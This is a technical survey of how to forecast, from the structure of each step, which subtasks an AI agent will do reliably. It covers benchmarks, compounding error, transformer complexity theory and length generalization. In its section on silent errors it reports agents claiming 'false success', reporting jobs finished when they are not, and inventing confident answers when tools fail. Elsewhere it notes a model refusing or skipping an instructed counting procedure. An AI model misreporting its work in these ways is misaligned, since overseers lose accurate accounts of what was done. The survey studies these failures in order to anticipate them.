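# Predicting which agent subtasks a language model will do reliably from the structure of the task

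## Subtasks, reliability and what a forecast has to say

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can carry out a job with many steps, such as opening a file, querying a database, running code and checking the result. Some steps are more reliable than others. The same agent may summarize a contract well and then drop two entries from a list it only had to copy. A structural forecast is an attempt to identify the unreliable steps in advance, without trial runs of the steps themselves, from their formal features (how long the input is, how much of it repeats, and how many changing values the model has to track). If such forecasts work, people who deploy agents can assign the doubtful steps to ordinary software, or add checks on their output, before anything goes wrong.

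### How an agent carries out a step

*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness, and the harness as everything except the model. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness controls, among other things, what the model sees, which tools it may call, where state is stored, when validation runs and when the run may stop. A tool is a function that the harness executes at the model's request. The model writes the tool's name and arguments as text, and the harness runs the call and adds the result to the text that the model receives next.

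A run's trajectory is its full record of messages, calls and results. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) treats dependability as a property of the whole trajectory, because a false assumption from an early step can stay in memory until a much later action relies on it and causes damage.

Unless a tool can open the source file itself, the model has to copy the data into the tool call. Giving an agent a database or a calculator therefore doesn't remove the copying.

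Nearly all current language models are transformers. They read text as tokens, which are often fragments of words. An invoice reference like INV-2026-00417 becomes several tokens, whose boundaries don't match its prefix, year and number. The network computes a set of numbers for each position in the text and refines it through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets a position use information from earlier positions, giving more weight to those that match it best. The network uses the final layer's output to compute probabilities for the next token. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

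A model produces each token in a single pass through a fixed number of layers, whether that token is "the" or the total of 300 receipts, so a long calculation may not fit in one pass. Written reasoning gets around this limit, at least in part, because the model writes down intermediate results and reads them back, which spreads the work over many passes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference with a deliberately simple task. The model gets a dictionary that pairs words with whole numbers, then a list of words, and has to keep a running sum of their values. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four additions in one turn, while its reasoning version, R1, managed more than 100. Those are 2025 models and the numbers will have changed, but a claim that a model can or can't do some step means little unless we know whether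 the model may reason in writing first.

### An expense agent with six steps

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines delegation as transferring authority and responsibility along with the work, with clear specifications and some basis for trust. The definition normally presumes tasks more complex than a system subroutine would handle. Excluding simpler tasks is reasonable for a theory of delegation but slightly awkward for forecasting, because many of the steps that cause trouble are ones a subroutine could do. The model is given these steps because they are part of a larger job that a subroutine could not do.

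Take a made-up agent that reconciles a company's expenses at the end of the month. It breaks the job into six subtasks, each with its own input and output:

1. Copy 40 invoice references into a tool call.
2. Count 300 receipts.
3. Find a supplier's latest approved rate in a file that also holds many earlier rates for the same supplier.
4. Keep an account balance correct through 60 updates.
5. Split a ledger by category, so that every line lands in exactly one part.
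6. Write a summary for the finance manager.

None of this takes much knowledge of accounting. A new clerk would probably worry most about the summary, the only step without a single right answer. A short script could produce or check the answers to the other five, and mistakes in those steps carry over into the summary, where they are hard to see.

### Average success, repeated success and silent errors

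*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models in five harnesses in November 2026, using 100 everyday tasks built from patterns in more than ten million user requests. Even the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed only 62.5% of attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed 61.9%. On a task similar to the expense example, reconciling freight charges, 40% of all submissions recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment.

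A run fails if it misses any one criterion, which lowers the headline number. In a task about choosing a restaurant, 522 of 531 attempts found the right place, but 331 failed solely because the answer didn't name the files behind the choice. When Koc and colleagues dropped the criteria on naming sources and on outdated information, GPT-6 Astra's score rose to 74.7%. Dropping only the outdated-information criteria raised it to 70.8%, which suggests that the strongest model still fails fairly often to tell a current record from a superseded one, the difficulty in step 3 of the expense job.

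The 62.5% is an average over attempts. A company that runs the same reconciliation every month cares more about whether it works every time, and here the figures are lower: GPT-6 Astra passed 75.1% of tasks at least once in three tries and 48.8% on all three. These two numbers carry more information than they appear to. Suppose every task were the same coin, with a 62.5% chance of success on each toss. Then about 95% of tasks would pass at least once and only 24% would pass three times out of three. The real figures sit much closer together. Roughly half the tasks passed every time, a quarter never passed, and the last quarter went either way. So failure belongs largely to particular tasks, which is the least one needs for forecasting from the task to have a chance. (It doesn't follow that the relevant property is structural. An unforgiving line in the grading would produce the same pattern.)

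Inconsistent judging, rather than the agent, may explain why results varied in some of that quarter. Koc (2026) notes in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* that another language model judged each run only once. Repeated judging of 40 submissions, with nothing in them altered, produced contradictory verdicts on six.

How much inconsistency is tolerable depends on whether a person checks the agent's work. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably can be a useful assistant yet unacceptable as an autonomous system. They found that reliability improved only slightly over two years in which accuracy rose.

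Neither the average nor the repeated rate distinguishes noticed errors from unnoticed ones. The company loses an hour if the expense agent stops and reports that the accounting system refused its call, but it may lose an invoice if the agent posts only 39 of the 40 and reports the job finished. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) uses the term "false success" for a claim of completion that the state of the system contradicts. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, false success made up 75.8% of failures among agent designs that explicitly signal completion, and its rate was higher on easier tasks.

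A related problem is that agents can invent answers when a tool is faulty. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), between 6% and 26% of runs with a faulty tool ended in a confident invented answer, typically because the agent had accepted bad data before any retry. Agents also rarely ask for help. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) looked at 219 failed runs on long chains of calls to simulated web services. The agent asked for clarification or reported that it was blocked in only seven of them.

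A step that fails silently 2% of the time can easily need a check more than one that fails visibly 20% of the time.

### The arithmetic of chained steps

If each step succeeds with probability $p$, and the steps are independent, then $n$ steps all succeed with probability $p^n$. At 99% per step, 50 steps all come out right with probability $0.99^{50} \approx 0.605$, or about 60% of the time. Sinha and colleagues turn the formula round to get the number of steps at which the chance of a flawless run falls to some level $s$:

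$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

With $s = 0.5$, a model that is right 99% of the time gets through about 69 steps, and one that is right 99.9% of the time gets through about 693. That difference would barely show on a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible job ten times longer. By the same formula, to finish the expense agent's 60 balance updates without a mistake 99 times in 100, the model could make no more than about one error in every 6,000 updates.

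All this rests on three unsafe assumptions: that the success rate is constant, that one step's outcome doesn't affect the next, and that the agent never repairs a mistake. When Sinha and colleagues planted errors in a model's record of its own earlier turns, its later accuracy fell as the share of planted errors rose, though the reasoning models they tested did not show this effect. *The Deterministic Horizon*, a 2026 study of long reasoning traces, reports an error rate of 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one.

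The chance of a flawless run depends only on the error rate while every earlier step is correct. If one mistake makes later ones more likely, runs that already contain a mistake get worse, but the chance of a flawless run doesn't change, so real chains need not do worse than $p^n$. In that case, averaging the success rate over all fifty steps, including those after the first mistake, and raising it to the fiftieth power underestimates the chance of a flawless run.

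Wan and colleagues tested the independence assumption with chains of up to 20 subtasks. GPT-5.5 solved 94.9% of the subtasks one at a time, which predicts a pass rate of about 35% for chains of 20 if the steps are independent. It passed 72.7%. Part of this gap is an artefact of grading, since the grader checked only a chain's final result and the earlier steps that later ones depended on, so some mistakes weren't counted. The rest plausibly comes from correlation, because a model that does well early in a given simulated world tends to do well later in it too. Wan and colleagues don't separate the two effects, so the whole 38-point gap shouldn't be read as evidence of competence. Still, $p^n$ looks more like a baseline for comparison than a prediction. Later evidence from simulated delegated workflows, where errors are sparse and severe, also fits badly with a small, steady risk at every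 step.

The same dispute exists for whole tasks. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent runs a constant risk of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task, which gives each agent a half-life. He has since withdrawn the idea, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, in favour of a risk that falls as the task proceeds. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that comparing different tasks can't show this. If risky and safe tasks are mixed, each with its own constant risk, runs of the risky ones tend to fail early. The remaining runs are mostly of safe tasks, so the average risk appears to fall even though it stays constant within each task. Repeated runs of the same task can distinguish the two explanations.

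### What a forecast has to state

A forecast that someone can act on states the step, the input size at which failures begin, the kind of error to expect and how confident the forecaster is. "Agents are bad at counting" is too vague to help the person setting up the expense agent, or to be proved wrong. Here is an invented example of a more useful forecast: "When asked to alphabetize names without running code, this model will start to lose names somewhere above 200 entries, and the output will look complete. I'm 80% confident of this." The forecast covers only this model working without code.

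A forecast should include the kind of error expected, because that determines how to check for it. Comparing the number of entries before and after will catch a lost name, but finding two swapped digits in an invoice reference requires comparing the output with the source.

Rabanser and colleagues measure two properties of confidence separately, calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that steps given a 90% chance of success succeed about 90% of the time. Discrimination means that steps that succeed were given higher chances than steps that fail. A forecaster who knows that one step in ten fails, and so gives every step a 90% chance, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which step to check.

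The grounds for a forecast also matter, because "it can't do that" has at least three meanings. One is that no transformer can do it, which is a mathematical claim about expressivity. It means that no setting of the weights computes the right answer on every input under stated limits, such as a single pass through a network of fixed size. More training will not help, though written reasoning or a tool might. Such proofs often concern inputs that grow without bound, so they may not apply to a task with 300 receipts.

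"Training does not find it" is a weaker claim. It means that suitable weights exist, but the usual training doesn't produce them, or produces a shortcut that works only on inputs of similar length to those in the training data. The evidence comes from training experiments, so different data or a different training method could overturn the claim.

A claim that a particular model does not do a subtask rests on measurements of that model under one set of conditions. On the running-sum task in 2025, GPT-5 with written reasoning carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn, while Claude 4 Sonnet carried out 432. A theorem about all transformers can't explain that difference, and the next release may close the gap. A forecast based on such measurements can give a specific input size, which a theorem often can't, but somebody has to redo the measurements whenever the model changes.

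## Theory: what a transformer can compute in one pass, in writing and in teams

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer updates every position in the text at once, so a single pass does many operations in parallel but few in sequence. In some tasks, each operation needs the result of the one before. If this chain of operations grows with the input, a single pass can handle long inputs only if there is some way to do parts of the chain in parallel. Much of the theory is about which tasks allow that.

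### Fixed depth and the class TC0

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, made the limit precise by comparing transformers with circuits. A circuit is a network of simple gates without loops. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. A threshold gate counts the ones among its inputs and compares the count with a set number. TC0 is the class of yes-or-no problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve when their depth stays constant and their size grows at most polynomially with the input's length.

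Merrill and Sabharwal proved that TC0 circuits can simulate any transformer that answers a yes-or-no question in a single pass, as long as its internal numbers have a precision of order $\log n$ bits on an input of $n$ tokens. So if a problem lies outside TC0, no setting of the weights lets such a transformer answer correctly on every input. The limit comes from the parallelism that makes transformers practical to train at huge scale, and Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that any equally parallel design would share it.

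TC0 is bigger than it may sound. Adding up a long list of numbers is in it, and so are multiplication and finding a median. The standard example of a problem believed to lie outside it involves shuffling five objects. Put five cups in a row and read out a list of swaps: second and fifth, first and third, and so on. Where does each cup end up? There are only 120 possible arrangements, so a person with a notepad would find this tedious but easy. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that the problem is as hard as any in the class NC1, which contains whatever circuits of two-input gates can solve at a depth proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. If TC0 contained the cups problem, the two classes would be equal, and most complexity theorists believe that they are not. (With four cups, oddly enough, constant depth does suffice.)

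That belief was still unproved in June 2026, when *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) listed strong lower bounds against TC0 circuits as a central open problem. In November, OpenAI and Anthropic proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP question, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026). That result doesn't settle whether TC0 and NC1 differ, but it would be unwise to assume the question will stay open for long.

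For forecasting, a bigger problem is that the theorem doesn't give the number of swaps at which a network will fail. Two swaps in a row amount to a single rearrangement, so a network can combine swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Sixty swaps take six rounds of this, and large models have dozens of layers. With a layer or two per round, a network could in principle follow the cups through 60 swaps, or even thousands, in one pass. The theorem limits the network only when the swaps require more rounds than its layers can perform. Merrill and Sabharwal make the same reservation about small inputs.

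Their assumption about precision is less of a worry. Real models compute with a fixed number of bits, such as 16 or 32, which is more restrictive than a precision that grows with the input. *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$* (2024) also extends the bound to precisions far higher than is practical.

### What written steps buy

The theorem stops applying once the model can read its own output, because the number of sequential operations then grows with the length of the text. For the five cups, the model can write down the arrangement after every swap, so each pass has to handle at most one swap.

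Writing only a few steps doesn't help much, however. Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that if the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the model stays within a class fairly close to TC0. With a number of steps proportional to the input's length, the model can do every task that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can do in one reading, including the cups task.

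Beyond that point, more writing keeps on buying more. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, write $\mathrm{CoT}(r(n))$ for the yes-or-no problems that transformers can solve in on the order of $r(n)$ written steps. They proved that for any reasonable $r(n) \ge n$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$,

$$\mathrm{CoT}(r(n)) \subsetneq \mathrm{CoT}(r(n)^{1+\varepsilon}),$$

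meaning that the larger budget solves everything the smaller one does and something else besides. The proof starts from two known translations. A transformer can reproduce $t$ steps of a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a step-by-step computer) in about $t$ written steps. A Turing machine needs roughly $t^2$ steps to reproduce $t$ written ones, because each pass looks back over everything before it. These translations alone give a very coarse separation, between $t$ and $t^9$, which Le and colleagues sharpen by padding the input with filler symbols. The theorem guarantees that harder problems exist at every level. It's no help in finding the level of a particular office task.

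In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved lower bounds on how much written reasoning specific tasks require. They studied transformers in which each attention head looks at exactly one position at a time. They showed that if the written reasoning grows more slowly than the input, then on long inputs it is possible to fix a small share of the symbols, say a tenth, so that the answer is the same whatever the other symbols are. For example, when the task is to check whether every entry in a list is a one, setting a single entry to zero determines the answer. But no such fixing works for parity, the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones, because changing any remaining symbol flips the answer. Reasoning about parity therefore has to grow at least in proportion to the input.

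The same goes for the middle digit of a long multiplication and for the median of a list. Reachability, the task of deciding whether one point in a network leads to another, takes written steps in proportion to the number of links times the logarithm of the number of points. For any task that can be done in one reading with a fixed amount of memory, the transformer needs either no written reasoning or an amount proportional to the input. When the amount is proportional, a cap on reasoning that is high enough for 300 records will be too low for some larger number.

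Amiri and colleagues trained small transformers on parity, with strings of up to 500 symbols, and the results largely matched the bound. The models still solved the task when their written reasoning included only every second or third intermediate result, but failed when the gaps were wider. Writing dots instead of intermediate results, which gives the model extra passes but nothing useful to read, helped much less.

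These bounds assume that attention picks out one position, whereas attention in real models spreads over many. The bounds may still apply to real models, because earlier work cited in *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2026) shows that one-position attention can express everything that ordinary attention with fixed precision can. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether another realistic version of the transformer would allow much shorter reasoning that training could also find.

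### How much information has to cross the text

Depth isn't the only possible bottleneck. Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transmission*, look at how much information can travel from one part of the input to another. Cut the input at any point into an earlier and a later part. Since attention only looks backwards, the network processes the earlier part without knowing what comes next. Their mathematical model, the bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO), lets exactly two things cross the cut:

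- a summary of $a$ bits, computed from the earlier part alone (the prefix bandwidth);
- $b$ tokens of the earlier part, selected in the light of the later part (the attention bandwidth).

Both sides may otherwise do unlimited computation, but the procedure has to work wherever the cut falls. A task is BAPO-easy if some fixed $a$ and $b$ are enough for inputs of every length, and BAPO-hard if the bandwidth has to grow with the input.

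Looking up an item by its position is about as easy as a task can be. The list comes first and the position last, so the later part of the input specifies which token to fetch from the earlier part, and one token is enough. Reachability is much harder. Suppose the input lists hundreds of links between records and ends with the question whether record A leads to record B. The first half of the list contains fragments of many paths, and which fragments matter depends on links that come later, so a summary made before seeing those links would have to keep nearly everything. Formally, with $m$ links, a summary of $m^{1/4}$ bits is not enough, even when combined with any number of fetched tokens that grows more slowly than $\sqrt{m}$.

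Schnabel and colleagues tested whether this division matches what real models get wrong. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and smaller models from the same families inputs of roughly 6, 50, 100 and 200 items, with 100 examples per setting and no written reasoning. Most models did well on most BAPO-easy tasks at every length. On the hard tasks (reachability, deciding which of two symbols is in the majority, and finding two numbers that sum to zero with a third), no model beat guessing at 200 items. Tasks closer to office work showed the same pattern. The models found the one negative hotel review in a pile far more accurately than they decided whether most reviews were positive. However, models also did badly on a BAPO-easy task, checking whether two strings of zeros and ones both have a one in the same position, probably because they lose track of positions.

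In theory, written reasoning removes the bandwidth problem. A BAPO that can write out its reasoning can solve any problem a computer can solve, with only a two-bit summary and three tokens crossing each cut, because it can write down the whole state of the computation after each step. In the tests, reasoning of up to 250 words helped the 2024 models only modestly. The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had no such cap, did very well on the hard tasks but sometimes used more than 10,000 tokens.

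Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) showed in *Reasoning About Reasoning* that, for majority, reachability and the number-matching task, the number of tokens a BAPO with fixed bandwidth must write grows at least in proportion to the input. They also found a flaw in the original model. A BAPO that copies out its whole input once can then solve any problem, because one side of every cut contains a full copy and may do unlimited computation. The lower bounds still hold, but claims about how few tokens are enough need a stricter version of the model, which they provide.

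Their experiments used inputs of up to 101 items and 500 examples per size. Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 soon fell to chance on all three tasks. With reasoning, it was nearly perfect, and the number of tokens it used grew roughly in proportion to the input. Gemini 2.5 Pro used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on 101-item majority questions but got only about three in four right. When GPT-5.2 reasoned in its answer instead of internally, 50 or 100 words closed only part of the gap on reachability and number matching, and 200 words closed nearly all of it. An operator who caps reasoning to save money therefore also limits the size of job the agent can do.

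The theories of depth, writing and bandwidth don't pick out the same tasks:

| Task | In TC0? | Bandwidth across a cut | Written steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an item by position | Yes | One token | None |
| Majority of two symbols | Yes, with one gate | Grows with the logarithm of the length | At least proportional to the length |
| Parity | Yes | One bit | Proportional to the length |
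| Five cups | Only if TC0 = NC1 | Seven bits | Proportional to the length |
| Reachability | Only if TC0 = NC1 | Grows with a power of the number of links | At least proportional to the number of links |

Parity is BAPO-easy because the earlier part can pass on a single bit, odd or even, and the BAPO model doesn't count the work of computing that bit. Under the bounds of Amiri and colleagues, parity needs as much writing as any task that can be done with a fixed memory. These results are compatible because each model leaves out what the other measures, but a forecaster who relied on bandwidth alone would miss the difficulty of parity and the cups.

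The labels "easy" and "hard" also exaggerate the differences at realistic sizes. Majority at 200 items only requires sending a running count across the cut, which takes eight bits, while the cups take seven. Majority counts as hard only because the number of bits it needs keeps growing with the number of items, reaching nine above 256. If real models fail at majority because they can't carry eight bits, then the "easy" cups are at or near their limit too. Schnabel and colleagues conclude from their tests that the usable bandwidth of real models is a small constant, but they don't measure it.

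Whether latest-value lookup, step 3 of the expense job, is easy depends on how attention is modelled. In the original BAPO, attention either selects a token or ignores it. If a supplier's name occurs twenty times and only one token may cross, it may be any of the twenty. Schnabel and colleagues also define a version in which attention scores the tokens and the highest-scoring ones cross. Giving later positions higher scores then selects the last occurrence, and a second layer of attention fetches whatever followed it. Latest-value lookup becomes easy in this version, though majority and reachability stay hard. Real attention uses scores, so the second version is the more natural guide, but it doesn't predict how sharply a trained model's scores separate the last occurrence from the one before.

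### Splitting the work among several agents

Dividing a long input among several models is another way around the limits of a single model. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues analyse teams in which $w$ agents each receive an equal share of an input of length $N$ and send one another one-token messages. They measure the total work, the number of messages, and the number of steps on the longest path through the computation, which is roughly the waiting time.

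Recall means finding the value that belongs to a key. One agent finds the value in its share of the input and reports it, so the waiting time and the number of messages stay constant however large the team is. The team can handle a longer input than one agent could, but any speedup doesn't grow with the team's size.

State tracking gains the most from using several agents. An agent can work out the net effect of a block of swaps without knowing the order of the cups at the start of the block, so all the agents can condense their shares at the same time and then combine the results in pairs. This reduces the waiting time from order $N$ to order $N/w + \log w$, and the agents send about $w$ messages. With 1,024 swaps and 32 agents, ignoring constant factors, condensing the shares takes 32 steps and combining them takes five, while a single agent would need 1,024 steps. The total work stays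 the same. No team can reduce it by more than a constant factor, because one agent can always do each agent's work in turn.

Splitting the work among agents does not speed up multi-hop questions, such as "Who is the boss of the friend of George?", because the second lookup can't start until the first has returned a name. If the facts are scattered across $w$ agents, a question with $k$ hops takes on the order of $k$ rounds and $k$ messages, and the total work rises to order $wk$ because every agent searches its share in every round.

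Giving every agent the whole input and taking a vote doesn't work, at least for parity. If each agent's reasoning can grow only with the logarithm of the input length $N$, the number of voters has to grow exponentially in some power of $N$. A team that divides the input among its agents and combines their results needs only $N$ agents to finish in the same time.

In tests with Llama 3.3 70B, dividing the work generally beat voting on all three kinds of task. When the task was to find one fact in a document of 10,000 to 100,000 words, voting scored zero in 5 of 121 combinations of document length and position, while a chain of agents never scored below 70%. Voting sometimes won when there were only four hops, probably because each extra round is another chance to make a mistake, and the theory doesn't include such mistakes. The researchers also scripted who talked to whom, so their results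 are evidence about well-organized teams. An agent that has to divide up a job itself may well organize it worse.

There is a separate argument for dividing work, which has to do with interference and applies even when the input is short. Wolf, Rothberg and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Hardness of Code in Large Language Models*, measure the difficulty of a problem by the average number of attempts, $A$, that a model needs to produce one correct solution. If a job $x$ consists of two unrelated coding problems $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the model solves them in separate contexts, it needs $A(x_1) \cdot A(x_2)$ attempts on average to get both right at once. In a shared context, they prove,

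$$A(x) \ge A(x_1)\, A(x_2)\, e^{\Delta (L_1 + L_2)/4},$$

with high probability for long enough solutions, where $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the lengths of the shortest solutions and $\Delta$ is a positive constant. The proof assumes that the presence of one problem adds random noise to the model's token probabilities while it works on the other. The noise pushes equally often towards and away from the right token, but it does harm on balance, because a long program has many places to go wrong and few ways to be right.

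Llama 3 8B did perform worse when problems shared a context. Solving two simple coding exercises together typically took about twice as many attempts as the formula for separate contexts gives, and sometimes ten times as many. Most pairs of harder, competition-style problems took at least five times as many, and some took 20 times as many. The 70B version handled pairs much better, but when Wolf and colleagues gave it four problems at once, most combinations again took more than five to ten times as many attempts.

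The exponential rate is less reliable than the direction of the effect. They estimate $\Delta/4$ at about 0.05 per token from the probabilities the model gives reference solutions. At that rate, solutions totalling 200 tokens would be $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times harder to produce in a shared context, which is far from the measured factors. The two problems were also unrelated. Steps of a real job often share information, and if they are split up, somebody has to pass that information along correctly.

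### From a theorem to a forecast

The lower bounds on written steps and bandwidth concern the worst case. A transformer "can't" do majority if it fails on some input of each large size, and the hardest inputs are near ties. Schnabel and colleagues tested majority on such inputs, with the winning symbol ahead by one. If 270 of 300 receipts have approval, a small sample is enough to find the majority, and the theorem has no bearing on how often a model would get such a question right. An exact count, however, depends on every receipt. So before applying a worst-case result to a step, it helps to check how close the step's ordinary inputs are to the worst ones.

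Results showing that a transformer can express a task are even weaker evidence of what a model will do in practice. The account balance in the expense job is a sum, and adding up a list is in TC0, so depth is no obstacle in principle. But DeepSeek-V3, as mentioned earlier, failed at four additions without written reasoning. Majority takes a single threshold gate, yet several leading models of 2024 did no better than guessing at it.

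A model also doesn't always use a procedure available to it. When Tomlinson and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to count symbols one at a time with its internal reasoning off, it often refused, or skipped the counting and gave a wrong total. With internal reasoning on, it got nearly all of these questions right.

Part of the explanation may lie in training. Amiri and colleagues draw on earlier work about sensitivity, the number of input symbols that would each change the answer if flipped. In parity, every symbol would. A transformer can represent such a function on long inputs only with weights so finely balanced that small changes ruin the result, and training rarely finds them. Writing out intermediate results makes the balance much less delicate. A task's sensitivity therefore affects what training finds as well as what the weights could express. The programming language C-RASP is a more systematic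 attempt to relate a task's structure to both.

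## Theory and training tests: which learned solutions extend to longer inputs

C-RASP addresses only whether a model that has learned a task on short inputs will stay correct on longer ones. This is called length generalization. A model that copies lists of 50 entries perfectly may have learned a procedure that works at any length, or one that only works up to about 50 entries, and its scores on short lists would be the same either way.

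### From RASP to C-RASP

Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav introduced RASP in 2021 as a programming language for transformers. A RASP program takes in a sequence and returns one of the same length. It can change each position separately or imitate attention by selecting the earlier positions that meet some condition and averaging their values. It has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. If a task has a short RASP program, some transformer can do it.

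Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, adapted RASP to predict when a transformer will extend to longer inputs. RASP permits operations that a model is unlikely to learn, such as dividing a position's number by two, which would require different weights for different input lengths. Programs in their restricted version, RASP-L, can compare positions and move to the next or previous one, but can't do other arithmetic on them. They conjectured that a transformer is likely to extend to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length. The conjecture also requires training data varied enough that no shorter program fits the training examples but fails on longer ones.

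They trained transformers from scratch on seven tasks. Four had short programs (counting from one number up to another, finding the most frequent symbol, sorting, and copying a list without repeats), and the models extended well to longer inputs on these tasks. For example, models trained to copy lists of up to 40 distinct tokens copied lists of 50 perfectly. They could not write a simple program for the other three tasks (addition, parity, and copying a string made of only two symbols). On addition and parity, the models did no better than chance on inputs five tokens longer than any in training.

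The conjecture also predicted the effect of changing a task's format. When the models wrote out a running odd-or-even result, with labels marking each symbol's position, most of those trained on strings longer than about 35 solved parity perfectly at length 50. But written steps lowered accuracy at finding the most frequent symbol. Zhou and colleagues had designed these steps to look natural to a person but require a more complicated program than the task itself.

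*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) doubts that the idea applies to large models. It accepts that a small transformer might happen to find a short program, but argues that a large one starts out mixing many computations chaotically, so a task with a short program isn't necessarily easy for it to learn. Zhou and colleagues also never fully formalized RASP-L, so they could report that they had found no program for a task, but couldn't prove that none exists.

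C-RASP, which Andy Yang and David Chiang introduced in 2024, fixes this. Its programs consist of true-or-false statements and counts. A program can count the earlier positions where a statement holds, add and subtract counts, and check whether one count is at least as large as another. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) added two kinds of positional operation. One restricts a count to positions a fixed distance back, such as the position just before, and the other marks positions in a repeating pattern, such as every second one. Below, "C-RASP" includes both.

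### A lookup program, and three tasks without one

A C-RASP program decides whether a string contains more a's than b's by counting both and comparing the counts. Looking up a key that occurs only once takes three lines. Let $Q_a(i)$ mean that position $i$ holds the symbol $a$, and let $\#[\ldots]$ count the positions $j$ that meet the conditions in the brackets.

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{PREV}_a(i) &:= \#[\,j \le i,\; j = i-1\,]\; Q_a(j) \;\ge\; 1\\
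\mathrm{PAIR}_{ab}(i) &:= \#[\,j \le i\,]\; \big(Q_b(j) \wedge \mathrm{PREV}_a(j)\big) \;\ge\; 1\\
\mathrm{NEXT}_b(i) &:= \bigvee_{a}\, \big(Q_a(i) \wedge \mathrm{PAIR}_{ab}(i)\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line checks whether the symbol just before position $i$ is $a$. The second checks whether $a$ followed directly by $b$ has occurred so far. The third makes $b$ the answer if the current symbol has already occurred with $b$ right after it. For example, if the input is "k 4 m 7 p 2" followed by a separator and the key m, the answer is 7 because the pair "m 7" has occurred.

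Trained transformers contain a mechanism that works in much the same way. In one layer, an attention head (one of several attention operations that run in parallel) passes each token's identity to the next position. In a later layer, another head, called an induction head, finds a position that has received the current token's identity and copies the token there. A model can copy a whole list by repeating this step, provided the list has no repeated tokens, because each token it writes identifies the next one to copy.

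Now suppose the key m occurs twice, as in "k 4 m 7 p 2 m 9", and the task is to find its latest value. Both "m 7" and "m 9" have occurred, so the program above gives two answers. A program can still find the *first* value by checking at each m whether another m came before it. But it can't check at each m whether that m is the last one, because counts don't include later positions. Numbering the occurrences doesn't help either, because the program would have to find the earlier position whose number equals the current total, and C-RASP can only compare counts taken at the same position.

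*Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) proves by reduction that latest-value lookup is impossible in C-RASP. A C-RASP program for it could be turned into one for a simpler task, which Huang and colleagues had already proved impossible.

Parity has no C-RASP program either, but for a different reason. C-RASP can count the ones in a string, but it can't find the remainder when that count is divided by two. It can compare the count with fixed numbers, but once the count passes the largest of them, the results stop changing, while parity changes with every additional one. (A program can check whether the *whole string* has even length, because it can mark every second position.) The same limit applies to exact counts. The last digit of a total shows whether the total is odd or even, so no C-RASP program can produce that digit directly for lists of every length. A short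 program can, however, check whether more than 150 receipts have approval.

Huang and colleagues proved that in any solution of the kind their theory covers, the computation over the second half of an input of length $N$ can receive from the first half only a number of bits proportional to $\log N$. That is enough for a total but not for an arbitrary string of $N/2$ symbols, so no such solution can copy strings with repeated symbols at every length. By the same argument, no such solution can add two numbers at every length.

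### What the theorem guarantees

Huang and colleagues prove their main theorem for an idealized learner. For each length $n$, the learner takes the transformers that can read up to $n$ tokens and are correct on every input of length up to $n/2$, and picks one whose complexity penalty is within $1/n$ of the lowest among them. The penalty rises with the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights, and any attention to distant positions that depends on position alone. If the task has a C-RASP program, there is some length $N_0$ such that for every $n > N_0$, the chosen transformer is correct on all inputs up to length $n$, twice the maximum length it was trained on.

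The proof uses the penalty to limit the learner to finitely many algorithms. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some input length, so once the training inputs are long enough to expose all of these mistakes, only correct algorithms remain.

Real training uses a sample of inputs rather than all of them, and it isn't guaranteed to find the solution with the lowest penalty. The theorem also doesn't give a value for $N_0$. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work in 2026 proved that no algorithm can compute such a bound for C-RASP in general.

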